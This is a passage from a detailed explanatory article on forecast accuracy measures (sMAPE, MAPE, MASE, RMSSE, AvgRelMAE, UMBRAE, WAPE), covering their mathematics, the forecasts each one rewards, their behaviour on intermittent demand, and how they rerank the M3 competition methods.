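|A − F| / ((A + F) / 2) = 2 × |e^r − 1| / (e^r + 1)

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^(−r/2) then gives

2 × |e^(r/2) − e^(−r/2)| / (e^(r/2) + e^(−r/2)) = 2 × tanh(|r| / 2)

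The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is almost equal to its argument when the argument is small, and levels off towards 1 as the argument grows. The table compares each term of the sMAPE with the logarithm itself.

| Larger value divided by smaller | Logarithm, as a percentage | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 230% | 164% |
| 100 | 461% | 196% |

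sMAPE gives a forecast of twice the actual value and a forecast of half of it the same score, 66.7%. With an actual value of 100, forecasts of 150 and 50 are both off by 50 units, but they get different scores because one is wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the other by a factor of 2. The symmetry Makridakis described and the asymmetry Goodwin and Lawton described therefore both follow from the same property, which is that the score depends only on the ratio between forecast and actual value.

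In *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*, Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen derive the sMAPE formula from general requirements and use it to explain why forecasters sometimes combine forecasts with a geometric mean. If one method forecasts 10 and another forecasts 40, the number with the same sMAPE distance from both is their geometric mean, 20, because it is double one and half the other.

The flattening in the last rows of the table is a separate problem from symmetry and may matter more. Increasing a forecast's error from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 adds only 32 points to its sMAPE. *Time Series Forecasting via Learning Convolutionally Low-Rank Models* (2021) gives an example in which both actual values are 1 and the forecasts are 10 and 1. The sMAPE is 81.8%, while the root mean square error divided by the average actual value is 636%. The paper reports both measures for this reason.

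Few managers would guess that an sMAPE of 66.7% means "wrong by a factor of two", or that a forecast of 150 for sales of 100 has an sMAPE of 40%, although *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* defends the measure on the grounds that stakeholders understand percentages.

### The forecast with the best expected score

A forecaster who knows how likely each outcome is still has to choose a single number, and the best choice depends on the measure. It is the mean of the possible outcomes for squared error and the median for absolute error.

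*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a forecaster who knows less can score better when forecasters aren't told which measure will be used. Its simulation of a very volatile asset compared a "statistician", who knew exactly how the values arose and always forecast the true mean, with an "optimist", who always forecast 5, and a "pessimist", who always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest squared error, but the pessimist had the lowest absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and by far the lowest MAPE. The optimist did best when Gneiting divided the errors by the forecast instead of the actual value. When the statistician could choose the best forecast for each measure, nobody did better on any of them.

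Gneiting also showed that the best forecast under the MAPE is the median of the outcomes after each outcome y is weighted by 1/y. Small outcomes get more weight, so this forecast is always at or below the ordinary median. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise* (2019) says "we don't know" which statistic minimises the MAPE or the sMAPE, but Gneiting had found the answer for the MAPE ten years earlier.

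For the sMAPE, calculus gives a condition that the best forecast has to meet. Raising a forecast F slightly changes the score for an outcome A at a rate of

4A / (A + F)²

As F rises, the score gets worse at this rate if A is below F and better if A is above it. When the outcomes form a continuous range, the two effects balance at the best forecast, which is therefore a kind of median in which an outcome's weight depends on its ratio to the forecast. An outcome close to the forecast has the most weight, and one ten times as large or a tenth as large has about a third as much.

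Many quantities that can't be negative, such as incomes or the sales of a product, roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. Suppose next month's sales have a median of 100 and their logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5. Sales then have about a two in three chance of falling between 61 and 165. The MAPE's weights of 1/y shift the median of the logarithm down by 0.5², so the best forecast under the MAPE is 100 × e^(−0.25), or 77.9. The sMAPE depends only on the absolute value of the logarithm of A/F, and the distribution of the logarithm of sales is symmetric around the logarithm of 100, so the best forecast under the sMAPE is 100. The best forecast under squared error is the mean, 100 × e^(0.125), or 113.3.

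| Forecast | Expected MAPE | Expected sMAPE | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.9 | **38.3%** | 42.7% | 70.0 |
| 100 | 43.4% | **38.4%** | 61.8 |
| 113.3 | 50.5% | 39.5% | **60.4** |

All three forecasts are based on the same perfect knowledge of the product. A firm that added up MAPE-optimal forecasts for many products like this one would underestimate its total sales by 31%, compared with 12% for sMAPE-optimal forecasts. The sMAPE is clearly better than the MAPE here. Its best forecast is below the mean, so the fear that it leads to inflated forecasts is misplaced.

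When a distribution is symmetric in units, the sMAPE favours a forecast slightly above its centre. If sales were normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the best forecast would be less than 0.1 above 100 under the sMAPE and about 96 under the MAPE. Goodwin and Lawton's asymmetry is real, but it hardly changes the best forecast when errors are of ordinary size.

In *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 competition, Kolassa (2020) argues that forecasters should therefore usually submit different numbers for different measures. Contestants who submit one set of forecasts to a competition with several measures can't do this, so some of the differences between their scores come from whether they forecast the mean, the median or another summary of the possible outcomes.

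### Rolling a die

Kolassa and Martin (2011), in *Percentage Errors Can Ruin Your Day (and Rolling the Dice Shows How)*, proposed rolling a fair die many times and forecasting the same number before each roll. The average roll is 3.5.

| Forecast | MAPE | sMAPE | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **52%** | 60% | 2.27 |
| 3 | 61% | 48% | 1.78 |
| 3.5 | 71% | 47% | **1.71** |
| 4 | 81% | **46%** | 1.78 |
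| 5 | 110% | 52% | 2.27 |

The best forecast by MAPE is 2, which is too low in two rolls out of three. This follows from Gneiting's rule. The six faces have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45, and the first two make up more than half of that. By sMAPE the best forecast is 4, although 3 and 3.5 are nearly as good. The *Error measures* chapter, which retells the experiment, notes that the sMAPE also favours a forecast other than the long-run average.

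The best forecasts for separate items don't necessarily add up to the best forecast for their total. The best forecast by sMAPE is 4 for one die but 7 for the total of two dice. By MAPE it is 2 for one die but 6 for the total of two. This is awkward for retailers, who want the forecasts for single products to add up to the forecast for the store. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs* (2022) gives an example of two products whose sales each follow a skewed distribution with a mean of 2. The best forecasts by MAPE are 0.693 each, or 1.386 together, but if the two products sell independently, the best forecast for their total is 2.674. Only means always add up, so the commentary recommends squared errors for forecasts that have to add up.

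### Demand that is often zero

sMAPE causes much bigger problems for products that sell in some periods and not in others. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and the tester counts 0/0 as 0%.

| Forecast | Score when demand is 0 | Score when demand is 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 200% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 200% | 199.6% | 199.8% |
| 5 | 200% | 66.7% | 133% |
| 9 | 200% | 10.5% | 105% |
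| 10 | 200% | 0% | 100% |

If demand is equally likely to be 0 or 10, forecasts of 0 and 10 tie for the best expected sMAPE, and a forecast of the mean, 5, scores a third worse. If the chance of no demand were 51%, the best forecast would be 0. At 49% it would be 10, although average demand would barely differ (4.9 against 5.1).

A forecast of 0 gets the best sMAPE for any product that sells nothing in more than half of all periods, however large its sales are in the other periods. Let p be the share of empty periods. A forecast of 0 scores 200% × (1 − p), and any positive forecast scores at least 200% × p, because it scores the maximum, 200%, in every empty period. If sales vary in the other periods, a smaller share of empty periods is enough. With the lognormal sales described above, no forecast can average below 38.4% in the periods with sales, so 0 becomes the best forecast once about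 45% of the periods are empty. Kolassa calls the zero forecasts that the sMAPE encourages for sufficiently intermittent demand "typically useless".

Kolassa also notes that when the data are counts, the best forecast by sMAPE is always a whole number. This follows from the identity with tanh. For positive arguments, tanh rises ever more slowly, so the score for a single outcome, plotted against the logarithm of the forecast, bends downwards everywhere except at the outcome itself, where it has a sharp low point. The expected score is a weighted sum of such curves, so it also bends downwards between neighbouring possible outcomes, and its lowest value between them is at one of the two ends. The best forecast is therefore always a value that could occur, such as the 4 on the die. A forecast of 1.4 units a week can never be the best one, even if the product sells that many on average.

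Absolute errors have a similar weakness, as with the spare part that sold nothing in seven months out of ten. But when demand is equally likely to be 0 or 10, every forecast from 0 to 10 has an expected absolute error of 5, so the mean does no worse than the extremes.

### What this does to stock

A warehouse that buys 20 periods' worth of the 0-or-10 product at once needs about 100 units, which is 20 times the mean forecast. The two forecasts with the best sMAPE lead to orders of 0 and 200.

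A shop that restocks before every period can sensibly hold 10 units, since that covers any demand, but the sMAPE does not favour 10 for that reason. The right amount depends on what a missed sale costs compared with an unsold unit, and the formula includes neither cost. In the lognormal example, a shop that stocked exactly its forecast would run out in 69% of months with the MAPE-optimal 77.9, in 50% with the sMAPE-optimal 100, and in 40% with the mean. Most shops would want to run out far less often, and running out in only 5% of months would take about 228 units. Planners reach such a figure by adding safety stock to the forecast, which requires an estimate of how widely demand varies. The *Error measures* chapter suggests simulating the stock decisions that follow from each forecast, since the method with the smaller error does not always lead to better decisions.

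Forecasters might also exploit a measure deliberately. In a post about the dice experiment on a blog of the software company SAS, Michael Gilliland warned that if a firm judges its forecasters only by MAPE, those who can do the maths will forecast too low on purpose, perhaps causing chronic shortages. Patrick Bower, a supply-chain director, called this a myth in an opinion piece in *Foresight* (2025). About 20 years earlier, he had led a consulting team that studied demand forecasts at several businesses. All of the businesses forecast too high, whichever measure they used, mainly because sales and marketing staff believed in their own plans. The team found a few cases of manipulation, but for other reasons, such as delaying bad news. Bower suspects that few sales staff know how their firm calculates accuracy.

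His account is a recollection and gives no figures, but it is plausible as a description of people. It doesn't apply to software that tries many methods and keeps the one with the best score, because the measure can bias that choice even if no one understands it. Tofallis writes in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* that using the MAPE to choose between methods systematically selects those whose predictions are too low. Choosing by the sMAPE would instead favour methods that forecast close to the median, or that forecast zero for a slow-selling product.

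### Training a model on sMAPE

Machine-learning models learn by repeatedly adjusting their settings to lower a score on past data, and some researchers use a percentage error as that score. Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios explain in *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling* that percentage errors are attractive because a model trained on squared errors neglects how a signal behaves at small values.

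The size of each adjustment depends on how fast the score changes with the forecast. For the sMAPE, this rate is 4A / (A + F)², as given earlier. If the actual value is 1, the rate is 3.3 for a forecast of 0.1 and 0.033 for a forecast of 10. Both forecasts are wrong by a factor of ten and have the same score, but the adjustment to the low one is a hundred times as large. A model that outputs the logarithm of its forecast avoids this imbalance, though its adjustments still shrink as the errors grow.

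When the actual value is 0, sMAPE is the same for every positive forecast, so periods without sales have no influence on the training. Suppose a part sells nothing in nine months out of ten and 10 units in the tenth, and a model has to learn one constant forecast, starting from any positive number. Only the month with sales affects the forecast, so it ends up at 10, ten times the average demand. Its sMAPE is then 180%, while a forecast of 0 would score 20%. Small adjustments can't bring the forecast down to 0, because every forecast just above 0 scores close to 200%.

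The floor in Suilin's msMAPE helps only partly. With the usual constant of 0.1, the empty months have only a weak effect unless the forecast is already small. For this part, a model whose forecast starts above about 2.6 units still climbs to 10, and one whose forecast starts below that falls to 0, so neither settles at the average of 1.

Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that evaluating intermittent series with the sMAPE in effect requires a method that can forecast exact zeros, such as a zero-inflated model, which estimates the chance of no sales separately from the amount sold. Such a model would improve the score but would not help a storekeeper decide how many parts to order, since it would forecast 0 for most months.

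On other data, the choice of training score seems to matter much less. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical comparison, tested whether methods rank differently under different measures and whether forecasts get worse when the training score differs from the test measure. It found only small discrepancies between the measures. This is expected when errors are moderate and roughly symmetric, as in the example with normal sales, where the best forecasts by sMAPE and by squared error differ by less than 0.1%.

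## Measures proposed as replacements

Most proposed replacements for the MdRAE and sMAPE change the denominator, because dividing by a single number close to zero causes the worst faults of both. The new denominators are mostly averages or totals, which are less often that small.

### Dividing by past errors: MASE

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler rejected every measure from the first M-competition and M3, and proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides each error by the average error that the no-change forecast would have made on the past data, one period ahead. With T for the number of past values and A(t) for the value in period t:

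Q = (1 / (T − 1)) × sum from t = 2 to T of |A(t) − A(t−1)|

MASE = (1 / n) × sum of ( |A − F| / Q )

For seasonal data, Q compares each value with the one from the same season a year earlier.

In the earlier example of a price that hardly moved, the RAE was 49. If the price had typically moved by 0.25 a month in the past, the scaled error would be 0.49 / 0.25, or 1.96.

Q is zero only if every past value is the same. If spare parts sell nothing in 70% of months, and the months are independent, about one part in 5,000 has no sales in a 24-month history. Averaging many past changes also avoids the infinite expected value that the RAE has. The chance that a single change is smaller than a small number s is roughly proportional to s, but for the average of k independent changes it is roughly proportional to s^k. The expected value of 1/Q is therefore finite if Q averages at least two changes,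 and the variance of 1/Q is finite if it averages at least three.

Franses defended MASE on statistical grounds. All the errors in a series are divided by the same Q, so scaled errors are as well behaved as plain absolute errors, and the Diebold-Mariano test works on them. This is correct, but Q cancels out of the test, which gives the same result for MASE as for the mean absolute error. The argument doesn't cover averages over series with different values of Q. Franses also rejected the sMAPE, but used the version that divides by abs(A + F) and has no upper limit. The usual version can't exceed 200%, so its mean and variance are always finite.

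### Where MASE misleads

A MASE of 1 means that the method's errors are as large as those of one-step no-change forecasts on the past data. This is an unfair standard for forecasts made many periods ahead. On a random walk, even the no-change forecast, which is the best one possible, has an expected MASE of about 1.8 over horizons 1 to 6 and 2.9 over horizons 1 to 18. Chen and colleagues calculated a MASE of 2.13 for the no-change forecast on the first six horizons of the M3 series. They found it confusing that a method could seem worse than itself, and attributed this to its errors being smaller on the test data than on the past data, when they were in fact larger.

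Hewamalage and colleagues suggest calculating Q from past forecasts made equally far ahead, though they admit this is more complicated and may be harder to interpret. According to a post on R-bloggers, a MASE of 1.3 "does not really mean anything", and practitioners probably would not use the measure.

MASE also depends on how much a series changed before the forecasts began. Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Mean-based error measures for intermittent demand forecasting*, repeat an objection by Kolassa and Schütz that two series with identical forecasts and outcomes can have different scores. If a method misses by 5 units on both, and one series used to change by 2 units a month and the other by 10, the scores are 2.5 and 0.5. This is reasonable if past changes indicate how hard each series is to forecast, but not if a series has just started to behave differently. Hewamalage and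 colleagues give an example of a series with a sudden break where the forecasts begin. One method has a MASE above 1, although it forecast the test period better than the seasonal no-change forecast did.

Short histories make Q imprecise. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a simulation study of Google's TimesFM-3 and classical forecasting models, measured how much Q varied between repeated samples from the same seasonal process. With 24 monthly values, Q averages only 12 year-on-year differences, and its standard deviation was 33% of its mean, compared with 9% for 200 values. Variation of 33% makes the average of 1/Q a little over 10% too high, and a sample with an unusually small Q can have a very large MASE. Comparisons between two methods on the same series are much less affected, because both methods' errors are divided by the same Q.

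Some testers add a small constant to Q to avoid dividing by zero, as *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) does, but the resulting score isn't sensible. With a flat history and a constant of 0.001, a forecast that misses by 1 unit would score 1,000.

MASE's averaging of past errors does not protect it from outliers in the forecasts. Chen and colleagues took ten values with forecasts that were about 10% off and made one of the forecasts extremely wrong. MASE and the mean absolute error both grew by the same factor, about 15.

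### Squared errors: RMSSE

Like other measures built on absolute errors, MASE favours a forecast of zero for a product that sells nothing in most periods. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which the organisers of the fifth M-competition used, replaces absolute errors with squared ones:

RMSSE = √( mean of (A − F)² in the test period / mean of (A(t) − A(t−1))² in the past )

For the spare part in the earlier examples, a forecast of 0 every month has a lower MASE than a forecast of 1. The forecast of 1, which is the true average, has a lower RMSSE, because its root mean square error is 1.61, compared with 1.90 for the forecast of 0.

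The R-bloggers post gives a similar example with 150 simulated values, about 60% of them zeros. It uses the first 100 to forecast the last 50. Forecasting zero had a lower mean absolute error than forecasting the past average (12.4 against 15.4) but a higher mean square error (418 against 265).

RMSSE has the same problems as MASE with flat histories, sudden breaks and long horizons, and it is more sensitive to outliers. If a method misses by 1 unit in each of nine months and by 10 in the tenth, the tenth month accounts for 53% of the total absolute error and 92% of the total squared error.

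### The geometric mean of relative errors

Davydenko and Fildes objected to the way MASE averages across series. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, recommended a measure they called the average relative mean absolute error. For each series i, a tester divides the method's mean absolute error in the test period by the benchmark's over the same period, which gives a ratio r. The tester then takes the geometric mean of the ratios, weighted by the number of forecasts n on each series:

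AvgRelMAE = (r₁^n₁ × r₂^n₂ × … × rₘ^nₘ)^(1 / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ))

The following example shows why they preferred the geometric mean. Methods G and H have these mean absolute errors on two series:

| | Series 1 | Series 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method G | 10 | 40 |
| Method H | 20 | 20 |

The arithmetic mean of the ratios is 1.25 whichever method is the benchmark, so each method looks 25% worse when compared against the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

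MASE divides both methods' errors by the same Q, so it avoids this contradiction, but its ranking can depend on how the two series behaved in the past. If Q is 10 for both series, G's MASE is 2.5 and H's is 2.0. If Q is 10 for the first series and 100 for the second, G's MASE is 0.7 and H's is 1.1. With the geometric mean, the two methods tie in both cases.

Davydenko and Fildes describe the arithmetic mean as biased towards the benchmark, since doubling an error adds more to it than halving one subtracts. A MASE above 1 therefore doesn't prove that the benchmark is better. The arithmetic mean can still be appropriate if a firm's losses are proportional to its scaled errors, because a doubled error then costs the firm more than a halved one saves.

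In their 2016 chapter, Davydenko and Fildes compared the measures on data from a maker of household and personal care products. The data covered 412 products and 6,882 monthly forecasts, and staff had adjusted 69% of the computer's forecasts by hand. The table gives the scores of the adjusted forecasts before and after the change.

| Measure | All adjustments: before | After | Upward adjustments only: before | After |
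|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% | 38.9% | 61.5% |
| Median APE | 25.0% | 20.0% | 25.5% | 20.7% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| GMRAE | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The staff's adjustments made the forecasts much worse as measured by MAPE, but reduced errors by 10% as measured by AvgRelMAE. For upward adjustments, MASE showed no change, while AvgRelMAE showed a 4% improvement, statistically significant at the 5% level. MAPE is the least trustworthy measure here because it penalizes high forecasts most and produces huge percentage errors when sales are low. Choosing between MASE and AvgRelMAE is harder because it depends on how much weight a few series with large relative errors should have.

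AvgRelMAE needs several forecasts per series; with only one, it equals the GMRAE. Having few forecasts per series biases it, but Davydenko and Fildes say the bias is usually negligible with more than five. A method with no error on one whole series scores 0, however large its errors on the others, and a nearly perfect series has a similar effect. If a method has twice the benchmark's error on nine series and a thousandth of it on the tenth, with equal numbers of forecasts, its AvgRelMAE is 0.94. Davydenko and Fildes suggest trimming the top and bottom 5% of values.

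The R-bloggers post argues that such perfect scores are rare and that relative measures are easy to explain, since a value of 0.96 means an error 4% smaller than the benchmark's. For intermittent series, it recommends the series average as the benchmark, because the no-change forecast can be exactly right throughout a test period without sales.

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) combined MASE with a geometric mean in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks mainly for testing models trained in advance on other series. They compute each model's MASE on each task, after checking that Q never came close to zero. They then divide it by the MASE of the seasonal no-change forecast, Winsorize the ratios at 0.01 and 100 (Armstrong and Collopy's upper limit was 10), and take their geometric mean across tasks. The geometric mean helps keep one unusual task from dominating the result, but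 MASE still uses an arithmetic mean across the series within each task.

### Adding the method's own error: UMBRAE

Chen and colleagues wanted to keep the RAE's comparison with a benchmark without having to choose limits for Winsorizing. They added the method's error to the denominator. With e for the method's error and b for the benchmark's:

BRAE = |e| / (|e| + |b|)

The denominator is never smaller than the numerator, so this bounded relative absolute error is always between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when the two errors are equal, and Chen and colleagues also set it to 0.5 when both are zero. In the price example, where the RAE was 49, the bounded error is 0.49 / 0.50, or 0.98.

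The unscaled mean bounded relative absolute error (UMBRAE) averages these values and converts the average back into a ratio:

UMBRAE = (mean of BRAE) / (1 − mean of BRAE)

As with the MdRAE, a score below 1 means the method is better than the benchmark. For the five series used earlier to explain the MdRAE, the bounded errors are 0.33, 0.38, 0.75, 0.29 and 1. Their mean is 0.55, so the UMBRAE is 1.22. For the same series, the MdRAE was 0.60 and the Winsorized GMRAE was 1.29.

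UMBRAE treats proportionally equal gains and losses against the benchmark alike. For example, error ratios of 2 and 0.5 become 2/3 and 1/3, which average 0.5 and give a UMBRAE of 1.

A drawback of the UMBRAE is that it understates large differences between a method's errors and the benchmark's. If the two sets of errors are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the UMBRAE is 1. If the method's errors then double, the MdRAE and GMRAE both rise to 2, but Chen and colleagues found that the UMBRAE rises to only about 1.67. By the same calculation, errors ten times as large would give a UMBRAE of about 5.5, and errors half as large would give 0.60 instead of 0.50. Chen and colleagues call this shrinking of differences the key to the measure's resistance to outliers. It also means that a UMBRAE of 0.8 does not mean the method's errors are 20% smaller than the benchmark's.

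When the benchmark is exactly right, any miss by the method scores 1, however small. If the spare part sold nothing in the last month before the test, a forecast of 1 every month has a UMBRAE of 4.5 instead of an infinite MdRAE, but the forecast of 0 still looks far better, with a UMBRAE of 1. Chen and colleagues mention the problem with exact benchmarks and say that the measure's statistical properties have not been well studied.

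Chen and colleagues also tested whether measures adjust to changes of scale within a series. Their series rises from 2 to 144, with each value equal to the sum of the previous two. One set of forecasts is always 20% too high. The other has the same ten absolute errors in reverse order, so it misses the first value, 2, by 28.8 (1,440%) and the last by only 0.4. MASE and GMRAE are the same for both sets, while sMAPE and UMBRAE are moderately worse for the second. Chen and colleagues count this in favour of UMBRAE, but whether it should count depends on the use. For example, a firm that loses a dollar for each unit of error would lose the same amount with either set of forecasts.

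### The logarithm of the ratio

The sMAPE is a function of the logarithm of the ratio between the actual value and the forecast, flattened for large errors. Tofallis proposed using the logarithm itself and averaging its squares:

score = (1 / n) × sum of ( ln(F / A) )²

Like the sMAPE, this measure gives the same score to a forecast of twice the actual value and a forecast of half of it. But being wrong by a factor of 100 scores four times as badly as being wrong by a factor of 10, whereas the sMAPE hardly rises. The best forecast under this measure is the geometric mean of the possible outcomes. For the fair die it is 2.99, below the average roll of 3.5. In the lognormal sales example it is the same as the best forecast under the sMAPE, so a firm that added up such forecasts would still underestimate its total sales.

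Tofallis simulated data whose errors grew in proportion to their values, and found that a measure based on the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to actual value was far better than the MAPE at choosing between models. This is a strong argument against the MAPE but not against the sMAPE, which has little of the MAPE's bias on such data.

The logarithm doesn't work if a forecast or an actual value is zero or negative. Organisers of some forecasting competitions, including one on shop sales during storms and one on restaurant visitors, added 1 to both numbers before taking the logarithm. This makes the score depend on the unit of measurement. For a month without sales, a forecast of 1 item gives ln(2 / 1), or 0.69. If the firm counts in thousands, the same forecast gives ln(1.001 / 1), or 0.001.

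### Total error over total actuals: WAPE

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) adds up the errors and the actual values before dividing:

WAPE = (sum of |A − F|) / (sum of |A|)

This measure is also called the MAD/mean ratio when it is applied to a single series. It can still be calculated if one month has zero sales, and months with low sales no longer dominate the result. Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 5 toys in January and 80 in December, but sells 10 and 100. The table shows how the shop's scores would change if it had forecast one of the months exactly.

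| | sMAPE | WAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 44.4% | 22.7% |
| January corrected | 11.1% | 18.2% |
| December corrected | 33.3% | 4.5% |

The shop's forecast was off by 5 toys in January and by 20 in December. The shop would work on its January forecast if it used sMAPE and its December forecast if it used WAPE. Most shops would probably choose December.

The WAPE is undefined if nothing sells in the whole test period. A part that sells nothing in 70% of months has no sales in about 12% of six-month tests. MASE is infinite far less often, because that requires a flat 24-month history. The WAPE also favors zero forecasts on such parts. For the spare part, it is 100% for a forecast of 0 and 140% for a forecast of 1.

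Trends cause a different problem, because the denominator grows with the series. If a method misses by 10 units every month, its WAPE is 10% on a series that stays at 100 and 5% on a steeply climbing series that averages 200. Hewamalage and colleagues make the same criticism for series whose level suddenly drops, where an unchanged error gets more weight.

If a tester adds up errors and actual values over all series at once, the largest series dominate again. In the first example, with the country's output and the clinic's admissions, the combined WAPE is 1.005%, and a perfect forecast for the clinic would lower it only to 1.000%.

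### Intermittent series

Several proposals deal only with series with many zeros. Kim and Kim's 2016 measure takes the arctangent of the absolute percentage error, which limits it to π/2, or about 1.57. But it shares the sMAPE's fault of giving every positive forecast the maximum error when the actual value is zero.

Prestwich and colleagues proposed comparing each forecast with the average demand that the underlying process would produce in that period, instead of with actual sales. For the spare part, which averages 1 unit a month, a forecast of 1 has no error and a forecast of 0 has an error of 1 every month. Any of the usual measures can then summarise these errors, and division by zero is rare.

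They tested this on simulated demand with three methods. Croston's method estimates the size of a sale and the time between sales separately, then divides the first by the second. The other two were simple exponential smoothing and always forecasting zero. The researchers assumed that a sound measure should rank Croston's method first, exponential smoothing second and the zero forecast last. The mean absolute error, the median absolute error and a MAPE that skips empty months failed to give this ranking on some of the data, while the mean square error and all the new measures succeeded. In further experiments, where sales came in streaks, the mean square error also proved unreliable.

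This is weak evidence that the new measures find the best method, because the order was an assumption. Prestwich and colleagues admit that some studies favour other methods and that some researchers will disagree. The measures are also harder to use on real sales than in a simulation, because the tester doesn't know the true average and has to estimate it, perhaps with a moving average. Methods that smooth the data in a similar way will then tend to score well.

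In 2014, Nikolaos Kourentzes proposed a related measure that compares each forecast with the average demand up to that period. If sales are 0, 0 and 4, the averages are 0, 0 and 1.33, so a forecast of 1 for every period misses by 1, 1 and 0.33. The measure suits stock decisions, which depend more on the rate of sales than on the month of each sale, but the first few averages use very little data.

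### Which measures suit which data

In the table, the benchmark is the no-change forecast, and the denominator of sMAPE takes the absolute values of the actual and forecast values separately. "Favours 0" means a forecast of zero can score best for a product that sells in less than half of all periods.

| Measure | Many zeros | Negative values | Flat history | Trend | Few series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
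| MdRAE | Can be infinite; favours 0 | Works | Works if the series moves in the test | Flatters most methods; can reward exaggerated trends | Resists outliers; barely responds to most improvements |
| sMAPE | 200% for any positive forecast of a zero; favours 0 | 200% whenever the signs differ | Works | Works | Resists outliers; low values can dominate |
| MASE | Usually finite; favours 0 | Works | Infinite | Works, but a steep trend makes Q large | One series with a small Q can dominate |
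| RMSSE | Favours the average | Works | Infinite | Same as MASE | More sensitive to outliers than MASE |
| AvgRelMAE | Can be 0 or infinite; favours 0 | Works | Works if the series moves in the test | Flatters most methods | One nearly perfect series can dominate |
| UMBRAE | Usually finite; favours 0 | Works | Works if the series moves in the test | Flatters most methods | Resists outliers; understates large differences |
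| Log accuracy ratio | Undefined | Undefined | Works if values are positive | Works | One forecast wrong by a huge factor can dominate |
| WAPE | Undefined if the whole test is zero; favours 0 | Unreliable if values are near zero | Works unless the test is all zeros | Changes with the level of the series | The largest series dominates if the tester pools them |

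## How the choice of measure changes the results of the M-competitions

Anyone can download the M3 forecasts and score them again to see how much the choice of measure matters in practice. Makridakis and Hibon scored them on five measures, and according to the University of Nicosia, their conclusions were much the same as those from the first two competitions: complicated methods were not generally more accurate than simple ones, combinations of methods did well, and the ranking of methods depended on the measure. Theta, which adds half of a series' past trend to simple exponential smoothing, had the lowest sMAPE.

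### M3 scored nine ways

Chen and colleagues rescored 22 of the 24 methods, along with the no-change forecast, on all 3,003 series. They used only the first six horizons, because every method had forecast those for every series. Their nine measures did not include the MdRAE; the closest was the GMRAE, which summarises the same ratios. The table gives the ranks of nine of the 23 entries.

| Method | sMAPE | Rank by sMAPE | By MASE | By GMRAE | By RMSE | By arithmetic mean of RAEs |
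|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 11.49% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| ForecastPro | 11.72% | 2 | 6 | 2 | 15 | 16 |
| ForecastX | 11.72% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| RBF | 12.26% | 6 | 19 | 19 | 8 | 20 |
| Autobox 2 | 12.47% | 10 | 23 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Single exponential smoothing | 12.68% | 12 | 18 | 21 | 1 | 3 |
| Robust Trend | 13.49% | 19 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Naive2 | 13.55% | 20 | 20 | 22 | 7 | 2 |
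| No change | 14.69% | 23 | 22 | 23 | 9 | 1 |

Theta came first on five of the nine measures and second to ForecastX on the MAPE and the mean absolute error. The same five methods took the top five places by sMAPE, GMRAE, AvgRelMAE and UMBRAE: Theta, ForecastPro, ForecastX, damped exponential smoothing and a combination of three kinds of smoothing. A firm choosing one method by any of these four measures would have picked a good one.

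The order is much less stable further down. The ten methods in places 6 to 15 have sMAPEs within 0.54 percentage points of one another, so a small change in how a tester averages the errors can move a method several places.

Crowding doesn't explain the largest changes in rank. RBF, a rule-based system that Armstrong and Collopy had helped to build, ranks 6th by sMAPE but 19th by both MASE and GMRAE. Robust Trend, which did best on Fildes's telephone data, ranks 19th by sMAPE but 4th by MASE, possibly because MASE gives the most weight to series that moved more during the test than they had before. Many of these series are growing, and methods that extend trends do well on them.

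### Why the no-change forecast scores 2.13 on MASE

On a random walk, the no-change forecast would already have a MASE of about 1.8 over six horizons, because Q is an average of one-step errors. Growth can add to this. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, worked out roughly what MASE to expect from a one-step no-change forecast when a series grows by a steady percentage on average. With m for the average growth factor and T for the number of past values:

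MASE ≈ m^T / ( (1 + m + m² + … + m^(T−1)) / T )

A naive forecast repeats the last value of a series. If the series has grown 5% a year for 30 years and continues to do so, this forecast has a MASE of about 1.95 even one step ahead, because the latest changes are much larger than the average past change. Its sMAPE one step ahead is 200 × (m − 1) / (m + 1), where m is the actual value divided by the forecast. This gives 4.9% however long the series is. Two growing series that are equally hard to forecast in percentage terms can therefore have very different weights in an average MASE, just because one has a longer history.

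### Outliers in M3

The mean of the RAEs gives the oddest ranking. The no-change forecast is first with 1.00, Naive2 second with 1.41 and single exponential smoothing third with 1.47, while Theta has 2.06 and Autobox 1 is last with 3.21. This is to be expected, since the RAE has an infinite expected value and tiny denominators inflate it more when a forecast is further from the last known value. The methods at the top stay closest to that value. Chen and colleagues had already left out the cases where the no-change error was exactly zero.

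They also looked at the individual errors of one method, ForecastPro. Its RAEs ranged from about 0.00002 to about 3,200, and roughly 10% of them were outliers even on a logarithmic scale. Applying Armstrong and Collopy's limits of 0.01 and 10 would have changed both extremes by a factor of several hundred.

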